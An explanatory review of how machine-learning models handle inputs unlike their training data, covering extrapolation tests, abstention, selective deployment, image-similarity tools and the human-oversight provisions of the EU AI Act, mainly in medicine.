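# Human review and escalation for AI predictions outside the training distribution

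## What it means for a prediction to fall outside the training data

Machine-learning models use patterns in past cases (the training data) to estimate something unknown about a new case, such as a patient's diagnosis or a borrower's risk of default. A trained model returns an answer for any input in the right format, even a case unlike anything in the training data, and the answer usually doesn't show that the case was different. Human review and escalation means catching such cases and passing them to a person with the knowledge and authority to decide them. The problem arises in medicine, chemical safety assessment, lending and driverless cars.

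*To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) gives a simple medical example. A model that recommends clinical decisions was trained on patients between 25 and 60 years old. A doctor enters the record of someone older, say 70. The model still produces a recommendation, although its training data included no patient of that age. This gap is at least easy to find, since a program can compare the patient's age with the lowest and highest ages in the data.

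The other example, a 50-year-old Hispanic patient, is harder to spot. The training data cover ages 25 to 60 and include Hispanic patients, so the record passes a check of each feature by itself. But the Hispanic patients in the data were all between 30 and 40, so the combination is new. A real record may hold dozens of test results and diagnoses, and a doctor reading it has no practical way to notice which combinations the training data lacked.

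### What the training data cover

The training distribution is the range of cases from which the training data came, including which kinds of patient turn up and how often. An out-of-distribution case is an input that differs in kind or in frequency from what the training distribution would produce. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022) describes a difference in kind, in which software that names skin conditions from photographs receives a photograph of a condition absent from its training images, so none of the answers it can give is correct. A difference in frequency is a matter of degree. For example, a pattern of blood results might occur once in a hundred thousand patients in the training population but every week at a specialist clinic.

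Formal definitions compare two collections of data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines new data as out-of-distribution when the joint probability distribution of inputs and correct answers differs from the one behind the training data. A hospital can roughly check this for a year's worth of records but not for one patient, because a single case has no distribution. It can only estimate how improbable that case would be under the training distribution, and someone must then decide how improbable is too improbable. Looser definitions don't remove that decision. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, applies *out-of-distribution* to data from a different time than the training data and possibly from different conditions. Taken literally, that includes every patient who arrives after training ends, so it doesn't help the hospital choose whom to review.

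In its stricter, geometric sense, extrapolation is prediction for a point outside the convex hull of the training data, while interpolation is prediction for a point inside it. Each record is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains every training point. A new record x lies in the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of the training records, which means x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where x₁ to xₙ are the training records and the weights w₁ to wₙ are never negative and add up to 1.

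The 70-year-old patient is outside the hull because no weighted average of ages up to 60 can reach 70. For the 50-year-old Hispanic patient, let a second feature be 1 for Hispanic patients and 0 for everyone else. A weighted average can equal 1 on that feature only if all the weight falls on Hispanic patients, and any weighted average of their ages is between 30 and 40, so this patient is also outside. With categorical features, the hull also contains averages that describe no real patient, such as one who is half male and half female. Yousefzadeh and Cao therefore count only the points of the hull that could be a real record.

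Extrapolation is a fair test of unfamiliarity with two or three features but not with many, as *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) explains. The paper cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of the earlier ones goes to zero unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For 100 features, that is roughly eleven trillion patients. The new point is not unusual, since it comes from exactly the same distribution as the old ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) explains that in many dimensions nearly all the volume of a region lies close to its boundary, and a new point almost always lies beyond the earlier ones in some direction. If patient records had enough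 features, a rule that sent every extrapolation to a doctor would send nearly every patient.

The hull can also miss a case that deserves attention. Suppose the training patients were all aged 25 to 35 or 50 to 60. A patient of 43 is inside the hull, because 43 lies between the youngest and oldest training ages, but no training patient was close to that age.

Chemists use a different term, the applicability domain. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) is guidance for regulators on models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure. It defines the domain as the space of chemical structures and responses in which the model makes predictions with a given reliability. This definition includes reliability, which a convex hull does not measure. Developers set the boundary before anyone uses the model, for example by naming the chemical classes it covers or the permitted ranges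 of certain measurements. When a substance falls near the boundary or is hard to classify, the OECD leaves the decision to a separate judgement of how reliable the individual prediction is.

The cases that a model's buyers want it to handle can also differ from the cases its training data covers. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the term operational design domain for the conditions under which a system's makers argue that it is safe. Their example is a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the intended domain, but the model may also have failed to learn a rare European sign within the domain if only a few training images showed it. The 70-year-old patient can easily be in the same position as the rare European sign, because the hospital bought the software for all adults but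 the training data stopped at 60.

### Unfamiliar, ambiguous and drifting inputs

An unfamiliar input is different from an ambiguous one, though the two are easy to confuse. If a thousand training patients had nearly identical records and half of them turned out to have a disease, the next patient with such a record is familiar but ambiguous, and 50 percent is the correct risk estimate. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, uses "ambiguity rejection" for withholding a prediction where the model cannot recover the right relation between features and answer, and "novelty rejection" for withholding one because the input is too unlike the training examples.

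Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases also need different remedies. If the fact that would settle an ambiguous case is missing from every record, more records of the same kind will not help, though another test on the patient might. More data also will not fix a model whose form is wrong, such as one that draws a straight line between two groups when the true boundary is curved. Developers can, however, reduce unfamiliarity by collecting more cases of the missing kind.

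A human reviewer may add more when a case is unfamiliar to the model than when it is ambiguous. A doctor looking at an ambiguous record has the same incomplete facts as the model and may do no better than guess. When a patient is unlike those in the training data, the doctor may know a good deal that the data never contained, from textbooks or from practice elsewhere. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between uncertainty from unavoidable randomness and uncertainty from gaps in what the model has learned. The first calls for managing the risk, and the second for more data, an expert's opinion or a decision not to automate. According to the paper, most clinical AI systems merge both into a single confidence score, so the doctor can't tell which response is appropriate.

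Drift concerns the whole stream of cases. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, defines data drift in its glossary of AI terms as a change over time in the distribution of a deployed model's inputs, which can make the model perform worse. Its examples include changes in patient demographics, disease trends and data collection methods. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the word more broadly to include moving a model to a setting unlike the one its data came from.

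Drift can occur even when every patient resembles those in the training data. The average age at a hospital might rise from 40 to 50 over several years while every patient is still between 25 and 60, a range the training data covers. Checks on individual records would find nothing unusual, but the model's error rate may rise if it was always less accurate for older patients. Only a comparison of many cases with the training data would reveal the change.

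*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (2026) distinguishes dataset drift, as when a new laboratory instrument shifts the measured values, from concept drift, in which the relation between the measurements and the outcome changes. New treatment guidelines can cause concept drift. The patients' records then look the same as before, but the correct answer has changed. Comparing inputs cannot detect this, so someone has to find out what happened to the patients.

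### Why a model can be confident and wrong

A classifier's confidence often does not drop when it receives an unusual case, because confidence only compares the answers on the classifier's list with one another. The classifier computes a score for each answer, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual formula, the softmax, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The largest percentage is called the confidence. Unless the developers have added "none of these" to the list, no part of the 100 percent is set aside for that possibility.

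*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a classifier that sorts pictures into cats and dogs and is then given a picture of an airplane. Training rewarded the model only for picking up features that separate cats from dogs. If the airplane shares some of those features, the model may label it a dog with high confidence, although it looks like neither animal. The same could happen to a chest X-ray model that can only output "pneumonia" or "healthy". A tumour casts a shadow on the image, and the model counts shadows as evidence of pneumonia.

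A model's formula can also make it more confident as inputs move away from the training data. Suppose a model uses age alone to estimate the chance that a treatment will help. It computes a score z = 0.1 × (age − 45) and converts it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At age 25 the estimated chance of benefit is 12 percent, so the model is 88 percent confident that the treatment will not help. At 60 it is 82 percent confident that the treatment will help. At 70 its confidence is 92 percent, higher than for anyone in the training data, and at 90 it is 99 percent. But the treatment might be dangerous for frail patients over 65. The training data contained no such patients, so the model could not have learned to lower its estimate at those ages.

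Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general version of this for a common family of neural networks. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units in effect divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula in each. An input that keeps moving outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region that extends forever. From there the scores change at a constant rate, the gap between the highest score and the rest keeps widening, and the softmax pushes the confidence towards 100 percent. The result holds for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network's weights.

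The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without bound, but pixel values cannot, so it does not apply directly to X-rays. Hein and colleagues also show that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored training points, by contrast gives nearly equal percentages to every answer once the input is far from all of them. Still, for the networks that the theorem covers, a rule that refers only low-confidence answers to a doctor can miss the cases least like the training data.

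A model can still be right about an unfamiliar case. For example, a treatment may work exactly the same way at age 70 as at age 60. Programs that look for unfamiliar cases compute a novelty score, which measures how much an input differs from the training data, not the probability that the prediction is wrong.

### The parts of an escalation rule

Any rule for sending unfamiliar cases to a person needs a detector, a threshold, an action on the case, a reviewer and a record. The detector computes the novelty score. A check on the range of ages would catch the 70-year-old, but catching the 50-year-old Hispanic patient requires a detector that examines features together. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, suggest running auxiliary programs beside the main model to alert clinicians to unusual demographics or rare combinations of variables.

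The threshold, which someone has to choose, is the score at which the software raises a flag. Lowering it means that fewer unfamiliar patients go unnoticed, but it also raises the false alarm rate, which is the share of familiar cases that the software flags by mistake.

The rule must also specify what happens to a flagged case. The software might show its prediction with a warning, or it might abstain, meaning that it withholds the prediction. Either can be combined with escalation, which means handing the case to a person who will decide it. The rule should also cover what happens until that person decides. A patient with a chronic illness can perhaps wait a few days for a specialist, while a driverless car has to act within seconds. Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan the response to an alert before deployment, including the immediate action, an assessment of how serious the alert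 is and the steps to correct the cause.

The reviewer needs both knowledge and authority. A specialist in the care of older people may well know how the treatment works at 70. A junior colleague who isn't allowed to overrule the software can't do the job, however well informed. Reviewers' time is also limited, and a hospital needs enough staff to cover the number of flagged cases multiplied by the expert time each one takes.

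The record should hold the input, the novelty score, the model's prediction, the reviewer's decision and, once known, the patient's outcome. Yousefzadeh and Cao propose that models log their extrapolations automatically. Hodge and colleagues ask for a log of every breach of a system's safety requirements during operation, because such breaches undermine the argument used to approve the system. A busy hospital will be most tempted to leave out the outcome, because it may arrive months after the decision. Without it, nobody can tell whether the flagged patients were the ones the model got wrong, or whether the reviewers did any better.

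## Proposals to send unfamiliar cases to an expert

A nurse who sees unfamiliar features in a patient may call a physician, and a physician may take a hard case to a committee of experts. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022) start from this practice in *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?* and argue that software should follow it. Several other authors share this aim, but some would have the model estimate its own uncertainty, while others would compare the patient with the training data. They also disagree about whether the law should require any of this and whether a hospital should exclude whole groups of patients in advance.

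### Models that can decline to answer

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue in *Second opinion needed* that medical models should be able to output "I don't know". They point out that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain.

To show what a single risk estimate leaves out, Kompa and colleagues trained a simple heart-disease model 1,000 times, each on a random resample of the same patient records. The estimated risk was 55 percent for one patient and 65 percent for another, and a doctor might well treat the two alike. But across the 1,000 versions, the standard deviation of the estimates was 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second. The researchers would ask for more information about the second patient before making a decision.

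Developers can build abstention into a model by assigning it a penalty. The paper describes one rule in which the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and α, a number between 0 and 1, for an abstention. If the model gives its best answer a probability of p, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the model should abstain whenever 1 − p is larger than α. With α at 0.1, it answers only when it is at least 90 percent confident.

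This rule fails when the model's confidence is misleading. The model described earlier, which estimated a treatment's benefit from age alone, was never more than 88 percent confident about patients aged 25 to 60, the range in its training data, but it was 92 percent confident at age 70. With α at 0.1, the rule would send every patient in the training range to the doctors and leave the decision about the 70-year-old to the model.

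Kompa and colleagues also describe a rule that separates prediction from the decision to abstain. The model f makes the prediction, a selection function g scores the case, and the model abstains if g(x) is below a threshold h. A developer could use the model's confidence as g, but that would bring back the same problem. Closeness to the training patients would work better here, because the 70-year-old would get a low score.

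According to the paper, a good uncertainty estimate should rise for unusual patients. For example, it should rise when a program that locates organs on MRI scans is given a scan of someone with situs inversus, a condition in which the organs are mirrored. Hein and colleagues proved that many networks grow more confident far from their training data, which is a reason to test whether each model's uncertainty estimate does rise in such cases.

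Kompa and colleagues would let the software still display its output when it abstains, since the purpose is to make a human look at the case. Strictly, this is flagging the case rather than abstaining. They say uncertainty estimates should become a required part of medical machine learning, but they propose no law and don't say who would enforce the requirement.

Five years later, *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* (2026) repeats the request and reports that most current models still can't meet it. The research team had used more than ten years of CT scans from its own hospital to build a model that estimates the risk from thymic tumours, which are rare. The radiologists mainly wanted to know how sure they could be about a new patient when the dataset could not grow.

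Evidence on models that do abstain is discouraging. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of models that read medical images and text, cites findings that abstention has almost no relation to accuracy and that models rarely abstain where it matters clinically. It also cites Jabbour and colleagues (2025), who found that clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. Hospitals therefore can't assume that an abstention is harmless, even when the model was right to abstain.

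### Reporting every extrapolation

Yousefzadeh and Cao leave the model's confidence aside and test the input. A program first turns every record into a row of numbers, coding categories as 0 or 1. It then looks for the weighted average of training records that comes closest to the new record x. In symbols, it chooses the weights w₁ to wₙ that minimise

‖x − (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)‖

with the weights again non-negative and adding up to 1. The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. If the smallest possible distance is above zero, x is outside the convex hull and the model has extrapolated. The program then subtracts the nearest point from x, one feature at a time, and the features with large differences show the direction of the extrapolation.

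In the example of the 50-year-old Hispanic patient, the training data held Hispanic patients aged 30 to 40 and other patients aged 25 to 60. Suppose the program measures age as a fraction of that 35-year range, to put it on the same scale as the 0-or-1 feature for Hispanic patients. The nearest weighted average of training records is then about 42 years old and 88 percent Hispanic, at a distance of 0.25. No record can have those values, so the authors' restriction to possible records changes the result. The nearest possible record is a 40-year-old Hispanic patient, at a distance of 10/35, or 0.29. The program would report that this patient is ten years older than the comparable patients in the training data.

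The result depends on the units, though. If the program measured age in years, the 40-year-old Hispanic patient would be 10 units away and a 50-year-old non-Hispanic patient only 1. The same test would then attribute the extrapolation to ethnicity instead of age. Changing the units can't move a record into or out of the hull, but it changes how far outside the record seems to be and which feature seems responsible. Any law requiring developers to report the extent of extrapolation would need to specify how to scale the features.

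*To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, the same two authors' other 2022 paper, reports how many cases fell outside the hull of the training data in three datasets. In Adult income, a standard benchmark taken from US census records, 52 percent of the test cases did. For 7 percent, no training record had the same combination of categories, such as occupation, race and native country. In a set of credit applications released by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, the share outside the hull was 54 percent. The third dataset came from a long-running study of US veterans with and without HIV. The authors split its more than a million records into fifths and compared each fifth with the other four. About 15 percent of the 209,715 records in a fifth were outside the hull.

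These test cases came from the same sources as the training data, so by the usual definition most of them were not out-of-distribution, and a rule that flagged every one would produce mostly false alarms. Yousefzadeh and Cao accept that some extrapolations are negligible but say a considerable share are not. They single out one woman in the Adult data, originally from Thailand, who was highly educated and had a managerial job but was in the lower income bracket. No training record was close to hers. The nearest point in the hull differed significantly in age, native country, race, education and weekly working hours.

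Neither paper shows that models make more mistakes outside the hull, and the authors say that a demand for such evidence is irrelevant. They compare extrapolation to public spending. Laws make governments publish what they spend, even though much of the spending is proper, so that the public can find the part that isn't. They argue that people should likewise be told that a model extrapolated, before anyone decides whether the extrapolation was bad.

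The comparison works well for disclosure, which the authors say adds negligible computation. It works less well for review, because an expert's time is expensive. The authors also call for review, writing that a model making a vital decision about a patient unlike any it has seen should be "mandated to report and elevate the case to human experts". If a lender applied this to every extrapolation in data like FICO's, its loan officers would have to look at about half of all applications. To justify that much work, the lender would need to know that the model performs worse on those applications.

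Yousefzadeh and Cao also drafted a less demanding clause for legislators. They suggested adding it to Article 13, on transparency, of the AI Act that the European Commission had proposed in 2021. It would require every decision by an AI system to come with a statement of whether the model had extrapolated and, if so, the attributes of that extrapolation. Article 10 of the proposal already required developers to identify gaps and shortcomings in their data, and Yousefzadeh and Cao thought it could serve as the basis for scrutinising what was disclosed under Article 13.

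The clause doesn't mention a human reviewer. In *Clueless AI*, their own summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Cao and Yousefzadeh (2022) also soften the duty to escalate by adding the word "possibly". They returned to the argument in a 2023 journal article, *Extrapolation and AI transparency*, but the Act the EU adopted in 2024 does not include their clause.

*To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* calls for expert review of extrapolation that is "statistically excessive" but leaves out much of what a hospital would need to apply the proposal, including a cut-off. The authors mention physicians and loan officers as reviewers but don't say what qualifications or powers they should have, or estimate the cost of their time. They omit the cut-off deliberately. They do not want to ban extrapolation, because it can lead to good decisions as well as bad ones, and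 they say that "no magic criterion" can tell the two apart without domain expertise. But this makes the proposal circular, because an expert has to look at a case to decide whether it needs expert review.

They are more convincing when they answer the technical objection that almost every prediction in high dimensions is an extrapolation. They reply that many applications use only 10 to 50 features, and that the test does separate some cases from others in those applications.

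### Withholding a model from whole groups

A hospital can also decide in advance which patients the software will not assess. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) considers a model that works well for most patients but badly or unpredictably for some. Developers could delay the model's release until it works for everyone, release it for everyone now, or release it only for the groups in which it performs well. The paper calls the third option selective deployment.

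Vandersluis and Savulescu's first of two case studies is a University of Cambridge model that predicts how breast cancer patients will fare under different treatments. The researchers trained it on data from almost a million women and offered it only for women. Data on men are scarce because about 100 women in the United States develop breast cancer for every man who does, and differences in hormones and symptoms make it unsafe to generalise from one sex to the other. Vandersluis and Savulescu think the researchers were right, because women needed the help urgently and men were no worse off than before. Releasing the model for men could have led to the wrong treatment, and delaying it would have denied very many women a benefit for the sake of equality with a small number of men.

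Melanoma is a harder case because the patients developers might leave out have also suffered historic injustice. The paper's example is DermAssist, a skin-disease app that Google released in Europe in 2021. The darkest skin type appeared in 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train the underlying model and in one of the 4,146 used to validate it. The model covered 26 conditions, so for many of them it had no example on the darkest skin.

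The authors think the developers' decision should depend on the kind of mistake DermAssist makes. If the app raises too many false alarms for dark-skinned people, more of them will see a specialist, and some will get treatment they would otherwise have missed. The app might then be worth releasing to everyone, along with accurate error rates for each group. If it does dark-skinned patients more harm than good, for example by missing cancers, there is a strong case for offering it only to light-skinned patients while researchers urgently collect more data. The authors treat both possibilities as hypothetical because DermAssist has not had a prospective clinical trial.

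Some readers will object that light-skinned patients should not benefit first when dark-skinned patients are already worse off. Vandersluis and Savulescu answer that anyone who fully accepts this objection would also have to deny the Cambridge model to women until it works for men. They follow the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that benefits to the worse off count for more than equal benefits to others but can still be outweighed. Their reply depends on the benefit to light-skinned patients being large, and they concede that nobody has proved this for DermAssist.

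Under selective deployment, human care replaces the model for everyone in the excluded group. The authors therefore want cheaper and easier access to human diagnosis for these patients, and better training for the professionals who see them. They say developers should tell the patients why the software excludes them and when that will change. They also warn that a company could build a product for the majority, promise to include the rest later and never do so. They want regulators to check that the delay has a good scientific reason and that the company carries out its plan on time.

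The approach works only if staff can recognise who belongs to an excluded group. Men would be easy to exclude, and so would Hispanic patients over 40 once somebody noticed that the training data contain none. Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge that the groups that matter may be subtle combinations that don't follow race or sex. Software that detects out-of-distribution cases could in theory identify such patients individually, but they cite technical work suggesting that it may be unreliable in high-stakes uses. If no workable method of exclusion exists, they would delay using the model for everyone. This is stricter than any of the other proposals because it makes reliable detection a condition of using the model at all.

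Google appears to have used a form of escalation in DermAssist, sending questionable images to a human specialist before users saw a result. The authors call this potentially "elegant", and it would also supply new training data. But they compare heavy use of it to the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine built in 1770 that had a person hiding inside. Users may not know that a human made the decision, and the company would need more specialists as the number of users grew.

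### Comparing one patient's image with the device's data

Coleman (2026), in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, favors selective deployment but objects to basing it on demographic group. A device may work well for a patient whose group is rare in the training data and fail for one whose group is common but whose scan is unusual. Coleman would base the decision on the scan itself. His paper, which the policy think tank Paragon Health Institute published in May 2026, proposes a voluntary tool called Digital Similarity Analysis.

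Coleman is concerned that AI devices often reach hospitals with little testing. He cites Windecker's study of 903 FDA-approved devices. About half had a reported clinical performance study, and the manufacturers of a quarter stated that no such study had been done.

The tool would do its work before the physician runs the AI device. It would compare the patient's image with the images used to train and test that device, and combine four measurements into one score:

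- how similar the image is to the training data as a whole
- what percentage of the training images are highly similar to it
- how similar it is to the testing data as a whole
- how similar it is to its closest match among the testing images.

Coleman would give the testing data more weight, because those images were used to check the device's performance. Outsiders can't tell how strongly any one training image influenced the device, since that depends on settings only the manufacturer knows.

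None of the four measurements reflects whether the device read the testing images correctly. If a patient's scan closely matches a testing image that the device misread, the similarity score goes up, even though the match is a reason for alarm. The manufacturer knows which testing images its device misread, so this problem looks fixable.

When the tool finds that an image is an outlier, the physician can decide not to use the device, use it but require a further check of the result, or use it and give the result less weight. Only the further check might involve another person, so the treating physician would often be the reviewer as well. This keeps costs down but helps little if she has little experience with such cases.

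Coleman compares his idea with three alternatives. In the first, an independent body would certify each device by testing it on patient data that the manufacturer had not used. The certifier would need images from many kinds of patient and scanner, and experts to label the correct answers. A software update could make the result out of date, and Coleman fears that rural hospitals could not afford certification. The second alternative is to assess only the training data, which would probably cost less. But a dataset can have the right mix of ages, sexes and races and still consist of images that look much alike, which doesn't help a patient whose image looks different. In the third, physicians would read the manufacturer's description of the training data and judge whether it fits the patient. Coleman doubts that they would do this consistently, because they often neglect drug labels, and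 he notes that manufacturers have commercial reasons to disclose little.

Coleman undervalues certification in his comparison. The expert labels that make certification expensive also let a certifier check whether the device gives correct answers. Digital Similarity Analysis measures only resemblance, and Coleman himself says an outlier result does not predict a failure.

The tool also might not measure the right kind of resemblance. An AI device learns its own filters for picking out features of an image. Copying these filters would expose trade secrets and require a custom tool for each device, so Coleman would use general methods of image comparison. One of them, the Structural Similarity Index Measure, compares properties such as brightness and contrast. Such methods should be good at detecting images from an unfamiliar scanner, a difference that no list of patient demographics would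 reveal. But they might also flag differences that the device ignores and miss a small one that its diagnosis depends on. Coleman hypothesizes that an intermediate level of detail will be enough.

Coleman says that the tool needs neither new legislation nor FDA approval. A manufacturer or a separate vendor could run it, and hospitals would upload images over a secure connection. He argues that manufacturers would want to offer it because it would make hospitals less nervous about buying their devices. This is plausible, but a manufacturer that runs the tool also decides how often to warn physicians against relying on its own product. An independent vendor would have less reason to set the warning threshold too high.

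The paper reports no trial of the tool. Coleman says the level of dissimilarity that should trigger a warning still needs empirical testing, and he suggests a pilot in the Veterans Health Administration, which serves more than 9 million people at 1,380 facilities. In his table of alternatives, he rates the tool's consistency as high and its cost as potentially low, but these ratings are predictions because nobody has yet tested the tool in a hospital.

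### Newer proposals for asking and deferring

Proposals from 2026 add a third option between answering and handing the case over. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests language models on invented patient cases in which some of the evidence is missing. The model can make a decision, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. The choice between asking and deferring matters because a patient with a missing blood result needs a blood test, and sending them to a specialist without one may only waste time. Scoring asking and deferring separately revealed differences between models that were hidden when the only choices were answering and abstaining.

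However, they could not score whether a deferral was correct, because there is no clinically validated standard for which cases a model should defer. They instead counted a deferral as the absence of a decision. They warn that needless deferrals can delay care and add to clinicians' workload.

*From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) applies a similar rule to software that outlines organs or tumours on scans. The software queries the clinician when a small correction will probably be enough. It defers when the case lies outside the conditions under which its developers have validated it, or when another question is unlikely to help. The developers choose the threshold for accepting a result by testing the software on outside data, then freeze it so that nobody can quietly loosen it later. The paper warns that its statistical guarantees assume that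 new cases resemble the validation cases, which can easily be untrue at a new hospital. Experts also disagree about where a tumour ends, and a hurried correction may be wrong, so the paper recommends that the software record how and when each correction was made and how confident the clinician was.

Reviews of particular medical fields now commonly ask for some kind of escalation. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* (2026), on joint replacement, recommends that programs detect cases outside their domain and that escalation pathways be defined. Programs that identify an implant from an X-ray mostly choose from a fixed list, which in one study held only three hip stems. Such a program will misidentify any other stem. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), on the choice of heart-rhythm drugs, says a system should abstain or lower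 its confidence when the drug, dose or hospital, and not just the patient, differs materially from those in the training data.

A contract can also impose a duty. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026) proposes a set of promises that an AI system should have to meet, including a "shift and uncertainty promise". The supplier would have to show that the system's confidence falls predictably as inputs become less familiar, and that the system defers to human review when appropriate. A hospital could require this evidence before buying, without waiting for legislation. But large hospitals can bargain for such terms more easily than small ones.

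### How the four main proposals differ

| Proposal | Mandatory or voluntary | Report or review | Person or group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kompa and colleagues | Should become required, but no law proposed | The model flags the case for a human to look at | Person |
| Yousefzadeh and Cao | Mandatory, under the EU AI Act | The drafted clause requires a report; the authors also want expert review | Person |
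| Vandersluis and Savulescu | Developers decide, with regulators checking their reasons | Human care replaces the model | Group |
| Coleman | Voluntary | The tool warns the physician, who may seek a further check | Person |

The hull test would flag both the 70-year-old and the 50-year-old Hispanic patient, but the drafted clause would only require the hospital to disclose the extrapolation, not to have someone review the case. With selective deployment, a hospital that knew the training data stopped at age 60 could send the 70-year-old straight to a specialist. It would probably miss the 50-year-old, because few hospitals would think to check the ages of Hispanic patients separately. A model that abstains when its confidence is low might still make predictions for both patients. Coleman's paper covers only medical images, so it would not yet help with either record, though he thinks the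 same approach could work for other kinds of data.

A hospital could combine the approaches by excluding the groups it knows are missing from the training data and running a test on each remaining patient to find the combinations nobody had noticed. This would also spare reviewers some work, since patients in an excluded group would go directly to the right clinic.

The dispute over legal mandates is harder to settle. Yousefzadeh and Cao fear that without a legal duty the information will stay hidden, and companies do have an obvious reason not to advertise the limits of their products. Coleman fears that a mandate would lock in an expensive remedy that doesn't work. His concern has some merit at present, because none of the four proposals gives a numerical threshold for sending a case to an expert, so a regulator would have none to enforce.

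## What laws and regulators already require

Neither the EU's AI Act nor US guidance on medical devices requires anyone to check whether a particular patient resembles the training data, or requires software to flag unfamiliar patients and send their cases to an expert. Both contain parts of such a rule. For example, the AI Act will require suppliers to disclose the limits of their models and hospitals to appoint someone who can overrule the software.

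### The EU AI Act

The Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that scores people's creditworthiness and much diagnostic software, which qualifies because EU law on medical devices already requires an outside body to assess it. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the hospital or bank that uses it the "deployer".

In the European Commission's edition of the Act, Article 13 lists what the provider's instructions must contain. They must state how accurate the system was in testing and name any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that could affect that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also report performance for specific groups of people and specify the input data or give other relevant information about the training data. A provider that knows its training patients were all between 25 and 60 would probably have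 to say so. If it never noticed that its training data included no Hispanic patients over 40, it has no known gap to disclose, though a regulator could argue that a simple table of age by ethnicity would have made the gap foreseeable.

The provider writes these instructions once, for all patients, and the doctor has to remember them when the 70-year-old arrives. Under the clause that Yousefzadeh and Cao wanted to add, every decision would have come with a statement about extrapolation.

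In the European Commission's text, Article 14 on human oversight requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets the person overseeing it understand its limitations, interpret its output, stop it, and watch for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". That person must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation. A doctor who distrusts the recommendation for a 70-year-old must therefore be free to ignore it.

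Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26 of the EU AI Act don't explicitly require a system to flag each prediction that falls outside its training distribution. A lawyer could argue that Article 14 implies this requirement, because doctors can't reliably spot unusual combinations of patient characteristics unaided, and a provider that offers no help has arguably not enabled them to detect anomalies. But the duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and "anomalies" may refer to software malfunctions, not to unusual patients.

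The narrower reading is more convincing because Article 14 requires case-by-case checks for one kind of system. When software identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work if it considers the check disproportionate. Lawmakers could have written a similar check for individual medical predictions if they had wanted one. Because people check every match, the rule also avoids having to detect unfamiliar cases, but a hospital would struggle to have two doctors confirm every prediction.

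Article 14 also requires that overseers be enabled to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should have corrected it. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting where people use it cause this bias. It also questions how anyone could enforce a duty about awareness. A general warning seems especially weak for unfamiliar cases, because even if the doctor knows that the software is sometimes wrong, she doesn't know that today's patient is unlike those it was trained on.

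Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers accuracy and robustness. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and says that providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this. Having software abstain when a patient is too unlike the training data would be one such plan, but the provider can choose another.

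Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a hospital that deploys the software must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This gives the reviewer the power to decide a case, but the required competence is in overseeing the software, so the Act doesn't require a specialist in the care of older people to see the 70-year-old.

Article 26 also requires deployers to ensure that input data is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, to the extent that they control the data. This is an imperfect test for unfamiliar cases because it suits a year's worth of records better than one patient's, and it compares the input with the system's purpose instead of its training data. If the provider sold the software for all adults, a 70-year-old's record is a proper input even if the training data included nobody that age.

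Deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think using it as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must also keep its automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months may be too short for a hospital to learn whether a prediction was right, since a cancer the software missed may not be found for years. Article 26 also doesn't require the hospital to add the patient's outcome or the overseer's reasons to the log.

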